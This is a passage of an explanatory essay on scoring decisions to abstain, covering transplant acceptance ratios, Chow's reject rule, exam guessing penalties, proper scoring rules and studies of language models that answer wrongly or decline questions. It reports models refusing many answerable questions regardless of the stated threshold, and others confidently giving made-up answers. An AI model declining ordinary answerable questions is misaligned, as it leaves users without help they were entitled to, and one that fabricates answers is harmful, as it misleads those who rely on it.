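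However, the ratio doesn't show caution that all programmes share. If every programme refuses a usable kidney, the refusals don't lower any programme's ratio. SRTR also refits its models to national data every six months, so if programmes everywhere became more cautious, the expected number of acceptances would fall and the ratios would stay near 1.

### Skipping down the list

A procurement organisation that fears an organ will go to waste may leave the ranked order and offer the organ to a programme that seems likely to take it. SRTR's representative told a committee meeting in November 2025 that the ratio no longer includes refusals after this point (OPTN, 2025). SRTR made the change in its July 2025 reports and planned to use a wider set of codes to identify such cases from January 2026.

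The purpose was to let a programme refuse an organ for all its patients at once. If a programme already knows it doesn't want a kidney, a quick refusal for everyone saves hours in which the kidney could deteriorate. The programme might otherwise have refused for one patient at a time, for fear of lowering its ratio.

The change hardly affected any programme's evaluation. Programmes usually accept organs early in the list, so the model gives later patients a very small chance of acceptance. After a programme has refused for a few patients, its expected number of acceptances is about the same whether it then refuses for 30 more or 1,000 more.

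### Filters that block offers

A kidney programme can also set filters, which make the matching system skip its patients for donors with certain characteristics. One aim of the new ratio, according to OPTN's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio*, was to encourage programmes to use these filters. Filters save time if they block only organs the programme would have refused anyway.

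Filters can also hide refusals. Suppose a programme accepts 5 kidneys when the model predicts 25, for a ratio of (5 + 2)/(25 + 2) = 0.26. It then filters out a class of older donors whose kidneys it never takes, although typical programmes would have accepted 10 of them. Its ratio rises to (5 + 2)/(15 + 2) = 0.41 and it no longer faces a review, but its patients receive the same organs as before.

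In practice, programmes with stricter filters have not had higher ratios. Yu, King and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Offer Bypass Filters under the Circular Kidney Allocation System*, cite this result from their earlier work as a sign that programmes use filters inefficiently. A programme with strict filters may also be cautious and refuse many of the offers that still get through. Researchers cannot tell how many of the blocked offers each programme would have refused.

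### Results so far

The official review of the new measures found no harm at the national level. Schnellinger, Gauntt and Noreen-Burns (2024), in *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System Two Year Monitoring Report*, projected the trends from before December 2021 to June 2024 and compared them with what happened. Fewer transplanted kidneys failed within a year than projected, and more patients joined the waiting lists for kidneys, livers and hearts. Hospitals used a larger share of potential livers, lungs and hearts than projected, and about the projected share of kidneys and pancreases.

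These results are better evidence about the announcement of the new system than about the acceptance ratio, which had been in use for only 11 months by June 2024. OPTN had not yet started using deaths before a transplant as a measure. The differences in organ use tended to be smaller when the researchers measured from the date the ratio took effect. The measures also applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers could compare the results only with a projection, which was based on years disrupted by the pandemic.

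Matching the projection is also a modest achievement for kidneys if the earlier trend was already bad. AOPO's *U.S. Organ Procurement Organizations Achieve Record Organs Recovered and Transplanted in 2024* reports that procurement organisations recovered 9,266 kidneys in 2024 that were never transplanted, 83% more than five years earlier. AOPO, which represents those organisations, blames policies that discourage transplant programmes from accepting organs. Its members also affect the figure, because recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors will increase the number that go unused even if programmes become no more cautious.

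Few programmes fall below the threshold for acceptance. Schnellinger and Shepherd (2025), in *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview*, report that 63 of the 731 active programmes met at least one of the criteria for review. Of these, 25 had a low acceptance ratio, 21 had too many deaths before a transplant and 18 had too many graft failures. Of the 25 with a low acceptance ratio, 17 were already under review or had left review within the past year.

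Too few programmes were beyond any threshold to show whether refusals caused most of the excess deaths on waiting lists. If they did, one might expect the same programmes to have low acceptance and high mortality. Only one programme met more than one criterion, but chance alone would lead only about two to meet two criteria.

Some programmes try to raise their ratio even when it is far above 0.30. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes a heart programme with a ratio of 0.73 that aimed in 2025 to raise it above 1.0 within six months. Its first step was to try to increase the share of offers it accepted from 5% in April to over 10% by July. A programme could accept more offers by answering faster or reconsidering habitual refusals, but also by taking hearts that its patients would be better off without.

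Large differences between programmes remain. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* compares how often 193 programmes accepted lower-quality kidneys. The typical programme accepted kidneys from 7.2% of the donors of such kidneys, and the middle half of programmes ranged from 4.6% to 10.8%. If two programmes were chosen at random, the more willing one was typically 2.86 times as likely to accept a kidney from a donor with poor kidney function shortly before death. Some of this variation may be sensible, because a programme with many older patients has more use for a kidney that will last only a few years.

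### Medicare's rules and payments

In 2019, Medicare dropped its survival requirement for re-approving transplant programmes, out of concern that it led programmes to avoid some patients and waste usable organs. New programmes must still meet a survival standard. Established programmes no longer face the Medicare rule that worried the staff in Newark, but OPTN still reviews their results.

In July 2025 Medicare began a six-year payment scheme called Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA), which is compulsory for about a hundred kidney transplant hospitals. Under its original rules, a hospital can earn up to 100 points a year: up to 60 for how many transplants it performs compared with a target, 20 for its offer acceptance ratio and 20 for how many of its grafts survive. A hospital with a high score receives up to $15,000 for each transplant in a patient with traditional Medicare. From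 the second year, a hospital with a low score must pay up to $2,000 per transplant.

Paying hospitals for the number of transplants they perform gives them a reason to use kidneys that everyone else refuses. Refusing such a kidney does not affect a hospital's acceptance ratio, but transplanting it counts towards the hospital's target. However, a transplant counts the same whether it saves the patient's life or leaves them worse off than if they had waited, and only the graft survival points discourage the harmful ones.

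Medicare chose the hospitals by selecting regions at random, so researchers can compare kidney use and deaths on the waiting list inside and outside the scheme. OPTN's measures do not allow this comparison because they apply nationwide.

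## Setting the credit for abstention

OPTN allows for justified refusals by reviewing only programmes with a very low acceptance ratio. An examiner or employer can do this more directly by giving each refusal a fixed number of points. The method goes back to Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which studied machines that read printed characters. When bad printing or noise in the equipment made a character hard to read, the machine could reject it instead of guessing.

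Suppose a machine reads characters, and each correct reading saves 5 cents of a clerk's time, each misreading costs 15 cents to fix, and each rejected character goes to the clerk as usual. If the machine's best guess has a chance p of being right, using it gains 5p − 15(1 − p) cents on average, which is above zero when p is above 0.75. Chow's rule is to reject a character whenever p is below this break-even point, which depends on the saving from a correct reading and the cost of a misreading.

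### Two scales with the same threshold

Let t be that threshold. The simplest score gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining.

Another scale gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. In the basic model's formula, (s + L)/(1 + L), the first scale has s = t and L = 0, and the second has s = 0 and L = t/(1 − t), so both give a threshold of t. Subtracting t from every score on the first scale and dividing by 1 − t gives the second. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model follows a stated threshold using a third version, with scores of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

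The table shows all three for t = 0.75.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Average score for answering when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |

In each row, answering beats abstaining at p = 0.8 but not at p = 0.7. However, a student who leaves all 100 questions blank scores 75 on the first scale and 0 on the other two.

The agent only has to know whether its chance of being right is above or below t. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a program with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same choice whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors matter when they put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the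 estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. For instance, a program that is overconfident about the digit 8 could have a higher threshold for 8s.

### Correcting an exam for guessing

Many multiple-choice exams have used a much smaller penalty, meant only to cancel the benefit of guessing. With k options, a blind guess is right with a chance of 1/k. If a wrong answer loses m points, the guess is worth 1/k − m(k − 1)/k on average, which is zero when

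**m = 1/(k − 1).**

With five options the penalty is a quarter of a point. The SAT, the American college admission test, used to have this rule.

If each wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a point on a question with k options, the threshold for answering is 1/k, or 0.2 with five options. A student who can rule out one of the five and guesses among the rest has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, and gains 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4) = 1/16 of a point on average. An examiner who wanted students to answer only when they were at least 75% sure would have to deduct three points for each wrong answer.

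The correction doesn't remove luck. Twenty blind guesses on five-option questions average zero points, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If nobody leaves a blank, the penalty doesn't affect the ranking, because a student with R right answers on N questions with k options each scores (kR − N)/(k − 1), which puts students in the same order as R does. So the penalty can change who comes top only by changing who skips questions.

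### From a threshold to a probability

A yes-or-no decision shows only whether p is above one threshold. To find p, an examiner could ask the person to state the probability, r, that their answer is right, and then pick t at random between 0 and 1. If r is above t, the examiner enters the person's answer, which scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. Otherwise the examiner records an abstention, which scores 0.

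Averaged over all values of t, a right answer earns

∫₀ʳ (1 − t) dt = r − r²/2,

and a wrong answer earns

∫₀ʳ (−t) dt = −r²/2.

The expected score is therefore pr − r²/2, which equals p²/2 − (r − p)²/2. It is highest when r = p, so the scoring rule is proper. The rule is also quadratic, because a misstatement lowers the expected score by half the square of the error.

For example, a person who is 60% sure but says 90% loses 0.3²/2 = 0.045 points on average. The exaggeration matters only if t falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time. The examiner then enters an answer that the person should have withheld, which loses 0.15 points on average, so the overall average loss is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 points.

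The statistician Mark Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of threshold rules like these. Chow's rule puts all the weight on one threshold, while the quadratic score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts very heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so the loss for being certain and wrong is unlimited.

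### When to ask for a probability

A probability is more useful than a decision when people with different stakes will rely on the forecast. A 30% chance of rain may be enough for a builder to delay pouring concrete but not for a walker to stay at home. A forecaster who said only "rain" or "no rain" would have to choose one threshold for both. Teachers also learn more about what students know when students give probabilities. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes exams in which students assign a probability to every option.

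A surgeon's estimate of p is harder to score, because the hospital can't check it if nobody operates. The hospital could still score the surgeon's estimate of q, the patient's chance without surgery.

Even under a proper scoring rule, people can also misreport a probability if they care about the decision it will inform. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a company that asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell well. The company will develop the product if the answer is above some threshold, and the division head may gain influence if the company goes ahead.

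Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the division head is scored by the quadratic rule above, and the influence is worth 0.1 points to her. If she thinks the chance is 0.4, saying 0.5 lowers her expected score by only 0.1²/2 = 0.005 points. She has a reason to exaggerate whenever her true estimate is between about 0.05 and 0.5. A surgeon who dislikes operating is instead tempted to state a chance just below the hospital's threshold.

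Boutilier proposes subtracting from the expert's score whatever she gains from the decision. Here the company would take 0.1 points from the division head whenever it developed the product. This works only if the company knows how much she gains. If it has only a rough idea, it can't guarantee that she will be honest, but Boutilier shows how to limit both her exaggeration and the harm it does to the company's decisions.

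### How people respond to a penalty

A student who wants the highest expected score never has a reason to leave a blank under the usual exam penalty for wrong answers, because even a blind guess is at least as good. David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel make this argument in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). They add that good instructions are very hard to write for students who have other aims or are not fully rational, and they recommend counting only right answers. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Yigal Attali went further in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), calling the penalty "irrational".

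Counting only right answers reduces the threshold to zero, which is safe in an exam because a wrong guess harms nobody.

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested how people respond to the penalty. In the experiment, 406 participants each faced 20 history questions from practice tests for the SAT's subject exams. Baldiga cut the options for each question from five to four. Some participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, and others lost a quarter of a point. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average.

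Without a penalty, all but one of the 102 participants answered every question. With the penalty, women skipped 3.7 questions on average and men 2.0. When the experimenter presented the questions as an SAT test, the averages fell to 2.0 for women and 1.1 for men.

Participants then had to answer all 20 questions, including any they had skipped, and say how confident they were. They got 39.1% of the skipped ones right. Skipping a question had therefore lowered their score by an average of about 0.391 − (0.609 × 0.25) = 0.24 points. Compared with men who knew as much, women were no less confident, but they skipped more questions and scored about half a point lower out of 20.

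Baldiga measured attitudes to risk separately, by offering gambles with the same payoffs as the questions. Every gamble had a positive expected payoff, since the chance of winning was at least 25% and the threshold was 20%. Yet the riskiest gamble that men accepted had a 39% chance of winning on average, compared with 43% for women.

One way to represent this caution is to suppose that a person minds losing a point w times as much as they like gaining one. With a penalty of L, that person answers only when

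**p > wL / (1 + wL).**

When L is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2 if w is 1, 0.33 if w is 2, and 0.39 if w is about 2.6. Under Chow's rule at t = 0.75, which deducts 3 points for a mistake, a person with a w of 2 answers only when they are at least 86% sure.

Attitudes to risk explained only part of the skipping. In the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, they account for less than half of the gap in skipping between women and men. Participants were also more willing to answer a question than to take a gamble at similar odds. About 65% of men and 80% of women turned down a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, but both groups skipped fewer than half of the questions on which they felt about 30% sure.

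The wording of the rule may also matter. In three experiments reported in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, participants said how certain they would need to be before answering a question in a hypothetical test. Prospect theory holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and it predicts that framing will affect guessing. The participants' answers fitted that prediction. But Baldiga cites a field experiment by Krawczyk in which presenting a real exam question as a chance to gain or to lose did not change how many students answered it.

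### Evidence from real exams

Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, studied what happened when Chile stopped penalising wrong answers in its national college entrance exam. Women had been skipping many more questions than men. They found that the change reduced this gap and also narrowed the difference in scores in maths, social science and chemistry, mainly among the strongest students. The whole country changed at once, so the comparison is valid only if nothing else affected women and men differently at the same time.

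Baldiga cites an analysis by Tannenbaum of SAT maths results from 2001, in which differences in skipping could explain up to 40% of the gap in scores between women and men. The College Board dropped the SAT's penalty for wrong answers when it redesigned the test in 2016, but the redesign also changed the questions, so simply comparing scores from before and after would not isolate the effect of the penalty.

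Rewarding blanks seems to have a similar effect to penalising mistakes. Iriberri and Rey Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, examined about 10,000 maths tests in which half the questions gave one point for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer. On those questions, female participants left significantly more blanks than male participants.

It is less clear that skipping lowers women's scores. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and by a larger margin on those with a penalty. Stronger students gained most from the penalty, and more of them were women. In Turkey's college admission test, Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that women skipped significantly more questions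 than men only in the quantitative tracks.

These results mean that cautious people will apply a higher threshold than the one set by formula. Asking for a probability can reveal this caution, though it doesn't remove it. Under the quadratic score, someone with a w of 2 who is 60% sure does best to say 43%. If answers that a person rates at 43% turn out right 60% of the time, the examiner can see the pattern over many questions and adjust for it, whereas blanks provide no such record.

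### Declining to avoid the work

In all these examples the agent's chance of success is fixed, but often it depends on how hard the agent tries. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of a right answer without effort and a 0.8 chance with it, and making the effort is as bad for the agent as losing 0.3 points. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns s.

Working and then answering is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Abstaining without working is worth s, so the agent works only when s is below 0.5. If the stakes call for a threshold of 0.6 and the employer sets the credit at 0.6, the agent does no work and always abstains, even though its chance of success after working would have been well above the threshold.

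Whether this result is bad depends on what a point is worth to each side. Being right 80% of the time earns only 0.2 points more than abstaining, which doesn't make up for effort the agent values at 0.3 points. But if a point is worth $100 to the employer and $10 to the agent, the effort costs the agent $3 and gains the employer $20.

The employer can fix this by multiplying every score by M. Working is then worthwhile when 0.8M − 0.3 > 0.6M, or when M is above 1.5. The threshold for answering is still 0.6.

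The two scales, which were equivalent when the chance of success was fixed, therefore affect effort differently. With t = 0.6, the second scale deducts 1.5 points for a mistake and gives 0 for abstaining. Working is then worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 1.5) − 0.3 = 0.2, which is more than 0, so the agent works. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2.5 times as large as on the first scale, while the deduction for effort is the same.

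However, an employer can't always take points or money away from an agent, and a cautious agent may still refuse. If the agent minds losses twice as much as gains, working is worth 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1 to it, so it abstains.

The problem is smaller if the agent can tell, after working, whether it has succeeded. Suppose it checks its answer and abstains the 20% of the time that the answer is wrong. On the first scale, it then earns 0.8 + 0.2s − 0.3 by working, which is more than s when s is below 0.625, so a credit of 0.6 no longer stops it from working.

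### Scores that reward a little more effort

A single threshold also does not reward effort that leaves the agent on the same side of it. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads. All biases are equally likely at the start, and the expert can first toss the coin as often as it likes, at a cost of c per toss. After k heads in n tosses, it estimates the chance of heads as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

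Suppose the expert is instead paid for betting on heads, and should bet only if its estimate is above 0.75. Its estimate starts at 1/2, and one head raises it to 2/3 and two heads to 3/4. Neither is above the threshold, so the first two tosses don't help the expert unless it goes on to a third. With the quadratic score above, the first toss alone raises the expected score by 1/72 of a point.

Proper scoring rules also differ in how much work they encourage. Neyman and colleagues derive an index that ranks them by the error in the expert's final estimate when tosses are cheap, and identify the rule that minimizes this error. For a wide class of rules, the error shrinks only with the fourth root of c, the cost of a toss. Halving the error therefore requires tosses that cost a sixteenth as much or, equivalently, scores worth 16 times as much.

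### Auditing declined cases

If the employer can't raise the stakes, it can check some of the refusals. Suppose an auditor reviews a share *a* of declined cases and deducts *F* points for each one where the agent did no work. With a credit of 0.6, refusing without working earns 0.6 − *aF* on average, compared with 0.5 for working, so the agent works when *aF* is above 0.1. With a one-point penalty, the auditor must check just over one refusal in ten. Doubling the penalty reduces that to just over one in twenty.

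Unlike a flat refusal penalty, a perfect audit doesn't penalize an agent that worked on a case and then declined it for good reason. But real auditors make mistakes. If they check 20% of refusals, wrongly condemn 30% of the justified ones they check, and deduct one point for each refusal they condemn, the expected credit for a justified refusal falls by 0.06, from 0.6 to 0.54. An agent with a 0.57 chance of success will then act when it should decline.

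Auditors must know the work well enough to judge it, so audits take up skilled people's time. Agents can also learn what auditors look for. For example, a surgeon could order a routine scan for every patient and write "not fit enough for surgery" in the file without seriously considering an operation. Auditors who know that a patient died may be too ready to believe the note, so it would help to hide the outcome until they have judged the decision.

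### Requiring a minimum coverage

An employer can instead require the agent to act on a minimum share of cases. Chow's 1957 paper also considered fixing the rejection rate and minimizing errors at that rate. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), this kind of limit is suitable when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining but there is limited capacity to handle rejected cases. For example, a clinic might use a program to read scans and have one specialist who can review 30 rejected scans a day.

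Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to control abstention: a penalty for each rejection, a minimum coverage, and a maximum error rate among accepted cases. They prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three. The program accepts cases whose expected error is below a cut-off, and may have to choose at random among those exactly at the cut-off.

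The three rules can give the same result one month and different results the next. Suppose an agent receives 100 questions each month. In an easy month, its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 for each of 40 questions, 0.80 for each of 30, 0.50 for each of 20 and 0.20 for each of 10. In a hard month, the numbers of questions at those four levels are 20, 20, 30 and 30.

| Rule | Easy month: answers | Expected errors | Hard month: answers | Expected errors |
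|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit of 0.6 for abstaining | 70 | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| At least 70% coverage | 70 | 8 | 70 | 20 |
| Error rate of at most 8 in 70 | 70 | 8 | 35 | 4 |

In the hard month, the minimum coverage forces the agent to answer 30 questions on which it has only a 50% chance of being right. The limit on errors has the opposite fault, making the agent withhold five answers that are 80% likely to be right.

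A minimum coverage requirement does discourage idleness. If the agent in the effort example had to answer 70% of its questions, it would work on those, because working is worth 0.5 and answering without effort only 0.2. It would still do nothing about the other 30%. It could also meet the requirement by adding easy cases to its list, or by declining freely for most of the year and then accepting almost any case in December.

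### Using what others achieved with the case

When a declined case goes to another agent, the result shows whether the case was possible. The simplest rule gives the first agent the same score as the second. But if the second agent succeeds 80% of the time, the first can expect 0.8 points per case for passing on every one, compared with 0.5 for working. The same problem arises when two surgeons share a patient.

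The employer can deduct points from the first agent for using the second one's time. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, studies programs that can pass a case to one of several experts, with a penalty that may depend on the case and may reflect the expert's performance or the computing power it needs. Suppose a specialist succeeds 90% of the time, but the agent loses 0.5 points for consulting it. The credit for passing on the case is then 0.4, so the agent rightly does the work itself. If the specialist succeeds 95% of the time and the deduction is 0.3, the credit is 0.65 and the agent rightly passes the case on.

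Another version withdraws the credit if someone else succeeds. If the credit is 0.6 points and a second agent solves the case 80% of the time, an idle agent that declines it can expect only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points. This version also penalises a less skilled agent for honestly leaving a hard case to a better colleague. The acceptance ratio for transplant programmes works in a similar but milder way, because a refusal counts for more when typical programmes would have accepted the organ.

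Both versions need a second attempt at the case, which may come too late for a patient. Like the acceptance ratio, they also fail to detect caution that all agents share. If an agent loses its credit for declining a case when a colleague succeeds at it, agents may agree to decline the same cases, or pass them on late and with poor notes.

### Reporting coverage and error separately

An employer that doesn't want to fix a threshold can publish two figures, the share of cases on which the agent acted and the share of those that went wrong. Readers can then apply their own stakes. Terven and colleagues show that, with payoffs of 1 − t, −t and 0, the average score per case is

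**coverage × (1 − error rate − t).**

Suppose one agent answers 90% of questions with a 20% error rate, and another answers 50% with a 5% error rate. For a reader with a threshold of 0.5, the first scores 0.27 and the second 0.225. At a threshold of 0.75, the second agent does better, scoring 0.10 to the first's 0.045. An agent that never answers has zero coverage and no error rate, so a reader can't mistake it for a careful agent.

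Collecting the second figure takes little more work than collecting the first, but publishing both doesn't settle how the agent should trade one against the other. If readers look mainly at the error rate, the agent will answer less, much as surgeons with published death rates refused patients. The agent can also improve both figures by taking on more easy cases, or by giving vague answers that count as answers but can hardly be wrong.

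Figures for several thresholds are harder to fake. The abstract of Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), notes that the error rate follows directly from how rejections change with the threshold. If raising t from 0.75 to 0.76 makes an agent reject another 2% of cases, its chance of being right on those was about 75.5%, so errors on them should make up about 0.5% of all cases. An examiner who knows the right answers can check this. If there are far fewer errors, the agent is underrating its chances and declining cases it should accept.

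## Language models and agents that may abstain

A language model produces text by predicting one word after another. When asked a factual question it can't answer, it may respond "I don't know", but it often gives a fluent wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In November 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB.

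Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and argue that the tests developers use to compare models are partly to blame. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

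No model can answer every question. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that has had only its initial training on text makes up answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear in the text only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline questions it can't answer, so the proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable.

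Most tests give a model no reason to decline. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the confidence threshold for answering is zero, as it is for a surgeon whose refusals count as failures. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests from popular leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know". Even that test may score a fair answer containing factual errors above "I don't know".

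Test scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version they release. A technique that makes a model more cautious can lower its accuracy, and a developer who looks mainly at accuracy may drop the technique.

The paper's main example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first gave the models only the questions and then added an instruction to always make their best guess.

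| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many mistakes. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead, 13.9 points to 12.9 per 100 questions.

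The last two rows show that GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge. When it had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. It would therefore have been right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined, so declining them was sensible for any user who minds a wrong answer even slightly.

The threshold is 0.5 for a user who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered and o4-mini on 21%, so neither was cautious enough for this user, and both would have scored higher by never answering.

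### Stating the rule in the question

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A made-up abbreviation does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a test doesn't state how it penalises mistakes, a model may abstain too often or too rarely only because it wasn't given that information.

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the scoring rule. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. An examiner can then ask the same question at several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

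They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
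|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and the check helped them further. The models generally abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. When a mistake lost 3 or 9 points (thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9), all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that never answered would have beaten them.

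A model can get most of its attempted questions right and still have a negative score. Suppose it answers 60% of the questions and gets 70% of those right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention scores zero, the model averages 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 3) = −0.12 points per question. Withholding every answer would raise its score to zero, and withholding only the doubtful ones would raise it further.

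The experiment was also meant to show that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the consistency check. Without a stated rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated rule that gave no credit for abstaining, accuracy rose slightly, to 0.73. But in that case, when the model's answers disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining, so some of the improvement came from changing the check to suit the rule. A developer could have made the same change for an ordinary accuracy test.

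Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model might follow a stated threshold in a test and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Does the model follow the threshold?

A model may abstain more under a stated rule just because the rule mentions abstaining, without comparing its chance of being right with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates this effect from actual use of the threshold. The main tests cover 12 versions of four small, openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Moon also ran some of the tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

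Moon stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording and, in half the tests, added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 questions that the 12 versions declined.

| Instruction | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

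At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it slightly, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Two paraphrases of the rule also produced different abstention rates, 35% and 10%, at the 0.75 threshold.

Four other models declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line, so they had room to decline more, but raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points to the share they declined. The small models had little room for an increase because they already declined 93%. They may have rated nearly all their answers below 50%, in which case they were right to decline almost everything at every threshold. But after correcting these models' confidence ratings against the known answers, Moon found that they could have answered 46% of the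 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and been right on 71% of those.

A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst version did so on 40%. Random variation or changes in the model's confidence between prompts could explain some of these reversals, but they would still mislead a user who relied on the threshold.

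Moon tested whether the models could apply the rule if they knew how likely they were to be right. Each model was shown its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and left only the numbers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question included, but their decisions about ordinary questions barely changed with the threshold.

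In some studies, larger models respond more to the penalty or the confidence threshold. Moon describes work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure. Wu and colleagues found that leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would have earned the highest score. The models did better when the researchers asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in separate steps. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that abstention hardly changed with the penalty. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the threshold but remained overconfident.

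Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, report another case in which wording mattered more than the penalty. They took multiple-choice maths questions, removed the right option, and let the model either pick one of the others or abstain. A right answer would have earned 4 points, and a wrong one lost 1. To exclude questions that were too hard, they looked only at those each model had always answered correctly when the right option was there.

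The models picked a wrong option on many of these questions even when they were explicitly told to abstain if no option was right. Among the six models in the main comparison, the share ranged from 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. When the instruction mentioned only the penalty, Gemini's share was 31.2%.

Changing the penalty had almost no effect. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time when a mistake lost half a point, 12.8% when it lost one point and 13.2% when it lost two. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores the penalty, because the penalties were small. With 4 points for a right answer, answering beats abstaining when the chance of being right is above 11%, 20% and 33% respectively. A model that wrongly gives an option a 50% chance should pick it in all three cases, and one that correctly gives every option no chance should always abstain.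 Kim and Jung would need much larger penalties to test whether a confident model abstains more often when mistakes lose more points.

### Rewards of plus one, zero and minus one

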